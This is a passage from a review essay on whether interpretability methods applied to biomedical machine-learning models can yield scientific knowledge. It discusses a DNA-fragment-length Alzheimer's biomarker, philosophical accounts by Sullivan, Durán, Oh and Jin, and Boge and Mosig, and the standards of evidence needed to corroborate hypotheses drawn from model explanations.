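The features that did not match any database are even harder to interpret. Between 95% and 98.5% of them tended to be active alongside annotated features. However, Kendiukhov sorted nearly all the features at each layer into 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would share a group with annotated ones. Kendiukhov accepts that this shared activity is evidence against random noise but does not show that the features have biological meaning.

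### DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

In 2026, researchers used a foundation model's internal features to propose a blood marker for Alzheimer's disease. The biotechnology company Prima Mente had built the model, Pleiades, which analyzes fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood, along with their methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA. The company trained a classifier on the model's activations to detect Alzheimer's, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. It then worked with Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, to find out what the classifier relied on.

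Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and used gradients to find the features that mattered most to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. The team had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

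A feature for length is not surprising in itself, since length is a simple property of the input and even an untrained network might represent it. The finding of interest is that the diagnosis depended on it. The team therefore tested length without using Pleiades' predictions. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 measures selected in at least 90 of the resamples. A logistic regression on these 11 then went to a separate group of 25 people, from a cohort called OPTIMA. The team put methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from through the same procedure:

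| Measurements used | AUROC in the 25 test participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation, so length is not clearly the better marker. Four times as many test participants would roughly halve the width of these intervals. Goodfire notes that validation in larger cohorts is under way. The companies that developed the model and the interpretability tools have a commercial interest in the result, so replication by an unconnected group would be especially valuable.

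Sample handling is a serious alternative explanation. White blood cells can break down in the tube after a blood draw and release DNA, so a delay before processing can change the mix of fragment lengths. If patients' samples had waited longer than those of healthy volunteers, a model could use fragment length to tell the groups apart without detecting the disease itself. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect confounders or artefacts of data collection.

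Two parts of the design reduce this risk. The OPTIMA samples were collected and sequenced differently, so an artefact specific to the first study should not have improved performance on them. The team also replaced each person's measurements with ranks across the 354 regions, which removes any change that affects all regions equally. But neither would remove a difference between patients and volunteers that occurred in both cohorts and affected some regions more than others. OPTIMA is also an Oxford project, so the two studies may have shared recruitment or clinical practices.

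The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51). Goodfire sees this as a sign that the marker might be specific to Alzheimer's. The result is evidence against a general signal of brain degeneration, but it does not rule out sample handling as the cause, because the Parkinson's study may have handled patients' and volunteers' blood the same way.

A laboratory could test the handling explanation by dividing each person's blood into several tubes, processing one immediately and the others after set delays, and checking whether the 11 measures change. A new study could then collect blood from patients and volunteers at the same clinics, under one protocol, with staff who do not know the diagnoses. If fragment length still predicted Alzheimer's, researchers would have a marker worth developing and could investigate which cells release the shorter fragments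 and why.

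## Whether an accurate model and a faithful explanation add up to knowledge

Goodfire and Prima Mente had a classifier that detected Alzheimer's disease and an explanation that pointed to DNA fragment length. They still measured fragment length separately and tested it in a second cohort. Philosophers of science disagree about how much researchers know before they run such tests. Some hold that a well-supported model can help people understand a disease even if no one can follow its calculations. Others hold that a model and its explanation, however good, only supply ideas to test.

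### Understanding a phenomenon through an opaque model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn about the world from a model whose workings they cannot follow. Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of housing, in which counters representing people of two races occupy a checkerboard. Whenever more than 70% of a counter's neighbours are of the other race, it moves to the nearest empty square. The board ends up segregated, even though being in a minority is not enough to make a counter move.

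Schelling's simulation gives a how-possibly explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could segregate a city without discrimination by institutions. Knowing when each counter moved, or which programming language the simulation used, would add nothing to this explanation. To claim that mild preferences do segregate real cities, a social scientist needs evidence about what people prefer and where they move. Link uncertainty, the shortage of such evidence, was high when Schelling introduced the model, and later studies reduced it somewhat.

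Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Dermatologists already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that routine check-ups include diabetes screening, so a record of the test does not set patients apart. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
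- The third predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones, so link uncertainty is very high.

Sullivan concludes that missing evidence, not opacity, limits understanding. The comparison shows that opacity cannot explain the difference between the three cases. However, someone had to find out that the third network used grooming before anyone could judge grooming's link to hormones. Sullivan allows for this, because she thinks researchers need a rough idea of what a network relies on, which saliency maps can provide, but not the details of its calculations.

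Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, doubt that good evidence for the link is enough. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Few models have a closer connection to evidence, yet its predictions do not describe how a protein folds. Jensen objects that the real obstacle is "mechanism uncertainty", or not knowing what causal process underlies the dependencies a model has found. Jensen would class machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which summarise observed regularities without representing their causes, as a curve fitted to drug doses and responses does.

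These objections narrow Sullivan's claim but do not refute it. Researchers have to assess link uncertainty separately for each question. For AlphaFold2, it is low when they ask what shape a protein has but high when they ask how the protein reaches that shape.

### Reliable processes and tools for exploration

Durán (2023) argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its output even if no one can show how it computed that output. Similarly, people often trust a thermometer without knowing how it works, because it has been right before. As Oh summarises the theory, evidence of reliability can come from the algorithm's technical robustness, from scientific practice (such as expert assessment), and from the process by which scientific communities come to accept it.

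The theory justifies belief in a model's outputs. The pancreas network outputs a diabetes score, so its reliability is a reason to believe that a particular donor has diabetes. This justification does not extend to the claim that fat near the islets contributes to diabetes, because the network does not output that claim.

Oh extends the theory to explanation methods, which scientists could come to trust through repeated validation. This would require a record of how often the features a method highlights matter in the phenomenon itself, and few fields have one. The experiments on human enhancers in mice provide such a record. Activity changed at a rate of 88% for motifs that models had marked and 69% for random blocks of DNA, so the odds of a change were about 3.3 times higher for the marked motifs. A biologist studying a similar enhancer could reasonably use that figure before editing anything.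 Measuring accuracy or faithfulness could not have produced the figure, which came from altering DNA in animals.

Exploration requires less than knowledge does. *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Zednik and Boelsen, 2022) describes three exploratory uses of explanation methods: refining the phenomenon that needs explaining, finding starting points for research into causes, and generating possible explanations. For example, if a model relies on different features in two groups of patients with the same diagnosis, the diagnosis might cover two diseases. An explanation method is worth using for exploration if it produces good leads more often, or with fewer resources, than a researcher's other ways of choosing experiments.

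### Mediated understanding and bounded factivity

In a 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Oh makes the stronger claim that explanation methods are legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge, and defends it with two principles.

Mediated understanding is the idea that knowledge comes from combining the model's behaviour, an explanation method, knowledge of the field, and empirical tests. An explanation reveals a pattern in the model, which suggests a hypothesis about the disease for researchers to test. Researchers in turn use their knowledge of the disease to choose an explanation method, and use test results to correct how they interpret later explanations. A scientist who follows this principle has to go beyond a heat map by stating a hypothesis, testing it, and changing her interpretation if the test fails.

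Philosophers call an account of explanation factive if it requires explanations to be true. That requirement creates a dilemma for neural networks, because a complete explanation would be as hard to follow as the network, while a simpler one must be partly false. Under bounded factivity, Oh accepts explanations that are true within stated limits. The scientist has to say where the explanation departs from the model, say under what conditions it holds, and derive predictions that could prove it wrong.

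For example, the LIME surrogate for the risk model, −3 + 5*A* + 4*B*, is exact for anyone with at least one risk factor. A researcher who publishes it with that restriction meets the requirement.

However, these limits only concern how well the explanation matches the model. The surrogate could match the model exactly within those limits even if the gene variant did nothing and people merely inherited it along with a harmful one nearby. Any conclusion about the disease therefore depends on the empirical tests in the first principle, and Oh does not specify how good they must be. In his main case study, on the pancreas, he treats the regressions as validation and the results as contributions to understanding diabetes. But the regressions included donors whose tissue had also been used to train the networks, so the tests were much weaker than his conclusion requires.

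### The argument that perfection would not be enough

In June 2026, Oh and Jin argued that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation cannot together justify a claim about the structure of a phenomenon. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check uses information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so combining the results cannot supply it. Oh and Jin support this argument with three cases.

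#### A confound that breaks elsewhere

The first case is the study of COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers in chest X-rays and did much worse at other hospitals. Swapping a marker changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the saliency maps that highlighted markers were faithful. But the maps highlighted markers and cloudy areas of lung in the same way. To classify the markers as artefacts and the cloudy areas as disease, people had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

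#### A confound that holds everywhere

In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease in every population that researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that a patient's posture during an X-ray could be such a feature. Suppose that sick patients always have a different posture from healthy ones, and that one model detects disease in the lungs while another detects posture. The two models make the same predictions for every available patient, so their validation results are identical.

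If posture and disease are not correlated at an added hospital, the second model fails there and the researchers are back in the first case. Otherwise, the models still make the same predictions and the new data don't help.

A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would let researchers distinguish the effects of disease from those of posture, but by assumption they have no such patient. They would have to add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions everyone identically. The first option requires knowing what the disease looks like, and the second requires knowing where posture should stop being correlated with disease.

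A faithful heat map could still show which of the two models the researchers have. A radiologist who saw that the model depended on posture would probably reject it, because she knows that posture is not lung disease. If the model depended on an unfamiliar texture instead, the map would be just as faithful, but no one would know enough to judge whether the texture reflected lung disease.

#### Identical behaviour with different internals

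In the third case, there is no confound and the model agrees with the phenomenon for every possible input, but it may reach its answers in a different way. Suppose a gene is active only when two proteins, A and B, are both present. The proteins might join and then attach to the DNA as a pair, or A might open the DNA so that B can attach. Both mechanisms produce the same result for all four combinations of A and B being present or absent.

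Suppose that one network detects the pair in a single step, and another first computes a value from A that determines whether B has any effect. Both predict gene activity perfectly, but faithful descriptions of their internal steps would suggest different mechanisms in the cell. If a scientist happened to have the network that matched the cell, her belief about the mechanism would be true, but only by luck. She would have had equally good evidence for a false belief if training had produced the other network. SHAP scores would not reveal the difference between the networks, because they depend only on inputs and outputs.

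This case is convincing about mechanisms, but less so about other kinds of structure. Suppose biologists had engineered cells with each of the four combinations, and the network had predicted the gene's activity in all of them. "Removing A switches the gene off" would then be a causal claim that is true of the cells as well as the network, and Oh and Jin count causal and counterfactual organisation as structure. Perfect reliability can therefore support some structural claims if researchers measured it on cases they had deliberately altered. Most studies instead measure reliability on held-out cases from the same source as the training data, where the argument applies in full.

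### Strong and weak readings

Oh and Jin distinguish two ways to interpret the result of explaining a reliable model. On the strong reading, the result is a how-actually claim, meaning that if the model depends on a feature and the explanation correctly reports this, then the phenomenon depends on the feature too. The three cases rule out this inference.

On the weak reading, the result is a how-possibly claim or a candidate hypothesis. It might also amount to objectual understanding, which is a grasp of how things in some domain are connected, perhaps only statistically, without an explanation of why. Oh and Jin accept this reading only if the description of the model fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or allows a test on the phenomenon itself. Until then, it describes only an instrument. The last condition is easy to meet. For example,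 the claim that islets lie closer to fat in people with diabetes meets it because anyone with tissue and a microscope can check it.

This position is narrower than Oh's earlier one. He had used Durán's theory to support explanation methods as sources of knowledge about phenomena, while Oh and Jin accept the theory only for predictions. The two papers are compatible, since Oh always required empirical tests, but they differ on what justifies a finding. In the earlier paper, an explanation method that is part of a well-run cycle helps justify the finding, whereas in the later one, outside evidence justifies it and the explanation only suggests what to look for.

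The gene-editing experiment on Sox2 and Nanog fits the later view. Damaging the Sox2 motif reduced Nanog binding, and this would be equally good evidence that binding in that region depends on the motif if the team had picked the motif at random. BPNet, the network that suggested the edits, can still be valuable afterwards, as Sullivan says of Schelling's simulation. It makes predictions for thousands of regions that no one has edited, and each successful experiment is a reason to trust those predictions a little more.

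### Replies to the argument

#### Prediction without understanding

One reply is that medicine already relies on treatments without knowing why they work. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. The philosopher Alex London, a leading sceptic of that requirement, argues that rigorous testing is often a better guide than theories of disease, many of which are uncertain. Other sceptics cite paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they work.

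Oh and Jin agree about prediction. If a network reliably detects diabetes, a doctor can believe its result without knowing how the network reached it. But the drug examples do not show that the same is true of discovery. Doctors know that metformin lowers blood sugar from trials in which some patients received it and others did not. The trials established a causal effect without identifying its mechanism, whereas a network trained on patient records has learned only associations.

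Even an established effect can become unreliable when no one knows the mechanism. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy. The naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons could cure it, and from 1797 the British navy gave all its sailors a daily ration of juice, but the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Some suppliers boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and West Indian limes replaced Mediterranean lemons. The failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C. The reply therefore holds for predictions made under conditions like those of the original tests, but not for claims about causes.

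#### Building causal knowledge into the model

Another reply is to train only models that share the phenomenon's known structure. A biologist who knows that protein A opens the DNA could build a network with a separate unit for how open the DNA is. A faithful explanation of this network would describe a real step in the cell.

Oh and Jin answer that the biologist put that step there herself. Such knowledge comes from outside the model whether it enters through the architecture, the choice of training data, or the interpretation of the results. The constraint also stops at some level of detail. The network has to represent openness, but it can calculate it in a way unrelated to how A opens DNA. If the biologist specified every detail, there would be nothing left to discover with the model.

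They are right that the premise comes from outside, but a modest premise combined with data can lead to a conclusion that neither contains. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) calls a question about a mechanism "identified" if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. In the two-protein example, both mechanisms imply that removing A switches off the gene, so the data on the four combinations identify that answer. The mechanisms differ on whether the DNA is open when only A is present, so the data don't identify that answer.

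McCormick's historical example is Gregor Mendel, who discovered discrete units of heredity without seeing a gene. Mendel chose traits with clearly separate forms, controlled which pea plants bred with each other, and considered a narrow set of hypotheses. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, the first generation had only round seeds, but about a quarter of the seeds in the next were wrinkled. If parental traits blended, the wrinkled form should not have reappeared intact. Mendel's assumptions and breeding design made this inference possible, but they did not settle the answer in advance. Building causal knowledge into a model can help in the same way if that knowledge has independent support.

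#### Outside premises in all of science

A third reply is that all science needs outside premises, so the need Oh and Jin identify is not unique to explanation methods. Boge and Mosig note that researchers must interpret any scientific model with background knowledge before it can help them understand a phenomenon. They think explanation methods differ from other models only in degree.

This reply is correct about the kind of support explanations need. A regression with readable coefficients can also predict perfectly without showing what causes what. Replacing neural networks with readable models, as Rudin recommends, would therefore not establish that an accurate model has captured the causal structure.

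In practice, though, explanations of neural networks usually need more outside support. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) argues that people build machine-learning models mostly without regard to the theory of the field they use them in. A physiologist who writes equations for insulin secretion has to commit to a process before seeing how well the equations fit. The developer of a neural network does not, so someone has to supply a theory after seeing the heat map, when it is easy to find one that fits. A network can also draw on thousands of features, which makes chance associations more likely.

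Following the philosopher Mel Andrews, Oh points out that theory influences even the data. The pancreas team's choice of six stains, for example, reflected existing ideas about diabetes. This choice limited the hypotheses the heat maps could suggest, but it did not commit anyone to a view of how fat or nerve fibres might lead to the disease.

### Holding explanations to scientific standards

Boge and Mosig argue that explanation methods can help people understand real phenomena if researchers make the resulting hypotheses testable. They regard a heat map as a representation from which a scientist with the right background knowledge may develop a scientific explanation, not as an explanation in itself. They compare untested interpretations to "just so stories" in evolutionary biology, where an inventive enough person can think of a use for any trait.

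A good test, on their account, separates rival hypotheses. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a result *E*:

[P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H* | not *E*)] / [P(*H* | *E*) + P(*H* | not *E*)]

P(*H* | *E*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the result, and all the probabilities take earlier evidence into account. The measure is 1 if the hypothesis explains the result perfectly, 0 if it is irrelevant, and −1 if it would perfectly explain the result's absence.

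Either diabetes or a hospital's preservative might cause the faint texture around the islets. Suppose that exactly one of them does and that each hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The team divides each donor's tissue between two laboratories that prepare it differently. The chance that the texture will depend on the donor and not the laboratory is 90% if diabetes causes it and 10% if the preservative does. If the texture does depend on the donor, the probability of the diabetes hypothesis rises to 0.9, and otherwise it falls to 0.1. The measure is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 for diabetes and −0.8 for the preservative.

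Now suppose the team instead retrains the network, which has a 95% chance of producing the same heat map under either hypothesis. Whether or not the heat map changes, the probability of each hypothesis remains 0.5, so the measure is 0. Getting the same heat map may show that the explanation is stable, but it doesn't help the team choose between diabetes and the preservative.

#### Three biomedical examples

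Boge and Mosig apply their standard to three studies. In the first, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue images and stained the same tissue to check whether the highlighted regions were cancerous. The results were consistent with the regions being cancerous. Boge and Mosig say the test improved understanding of the model, since biologists already knew what tumour tissue was.

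Wagner and colleagues predicted which tumours had microsatellite instability, in which faulty DNA repair lets mutations build up in short repeated stretches of DNA. One heat map highlighted areas rich in mucus, which researchers had already linked to the instability. Boge and Mosig object that the map was interpreted using existing theory, so its agreement with that theory was not a new test of the theory.

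Boge and Mosig consider the third study a success. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which drug-like compounds act on two particular biological targets rather than just one. Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure in several of the two-target compounds. The team then found earlier laboratory work on a separate group of caffeine-based compounds that acted on both monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme, and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left.

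That conclusion is too strong. The search of earlier publications found a supporting case but did not compare similar compounds with and without the caffeine structure. Chemists may also have tested caffeine-based compounds on these targets more often than other compounds, which would make positive results easier to find. A few compounds in the original data contained the structure and acted on only one target, so the structure alone cannot be enough to make a compound act on more than one. Boge and Mosig write that better evidence would come from altering the caffeine part of a compound, or from testing large and varied groups of compounds with and without it.

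#### Stricter critics

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the explanations produced by explanation methods often fail the standards of scientific explanation, which they tie to causal relationships, knowledge of the field or experimental evidence. They recommend that experts verify a system's predictions instead, and that researchers not use analysis of a model's internals to make claims about the real world.

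The critics mainly ask whether users should trust AI systems, and verification may be enough for a diagnostic tool. It would not help a biologist looking for a cause, because checking predictions only measures reliability. Abandoning explanation methods would also mean losing the hypotheses they suggest, some of which have survived good tests. The critics' point about terminology is still useful, since calling a heat map an explanation can suggest that someone has explained the disease.

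Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, want explanations from medical AI to meet standards from the philosophy of medicine. One such standard, from Federica Russo and Jon Williamson, is that a causal claim needs evidence both that the cause changes the probability of the effect and that a mechanism connects them. In bowel cancer, contact between tumour and fat predicts worse survival in many studies, which is good evidence of the first kind, but the mechanism is unknown. By this standard, no one has yet shown that the contact makes the cancer more dangerous.

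The requirement makes sense when the evidence is observational, because a known mechanism can help rule out confounding. It is less convincing for randomised trials, which can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Mattioli and Pelillo acknowledge that the right kind of causal evidence depends on the clinical task.

### What counts as good corroboration

Oh and Jin do not say what counts as good corroboration. McCormick gives the most specific answer, which is that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that identify it, run tests that distinguish it from rival mechanisms, or report which rivals remain.

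The theory that bad air causes disease shows why more evidence of the same kind may not help decide between two explanations. Foul smells predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up cities often improved health, as the theory implied. But microbes and smells tended to occur in the same places, so more records of smells and illness would have fitted germ theory too. Germ theory became convincing when new evidence separated exposure to microbes from exposure to bad air.

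The evidence that researchers need therefore depends on the claim and on its most plausible rivals. For the fat cells in the pancreas, it might look like this:

| Claim | A rival that fits the same model and heat maps | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Islets lie closer to fat in people with diabetes | The difference arose by chance in the training donors | The same measurement in new donors |
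| Nearby fat impairs the islets | Diabetes changes where fat accumulates | Altering the fat in animals and measuring insulin secretion |
| A substance released by fat causes the damage | Fat harms the islets in another way | Blocking the substance while leaving the fat in place |

Each row needs its own evidence. Repeating the distance measurement in 10,000 new donors, for example, would make the association very secure but would not show whether the fat or the diabetes came first.

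An explanation that agrees with existing biology can make a hypothesis more plausible before it is tested, which helps a laboratory decide what to test first. But the agreement is not separate confirmation if researchers used the same biology to interpret the explanation. Agreement between several explanation methods has a similar weakness, because they all describe the same model.

No experiment excludes every conceivable rival explanation, but researchers can know something without excluding them all. They need to address the rivals that someone has reason to take seriously and name those that remain. Avsec and colleagues did this for Nanog's spacing rule. The binding measurements supported the rule itself, and the team named two mechanisms that could produce it but did not claim to know which was right.
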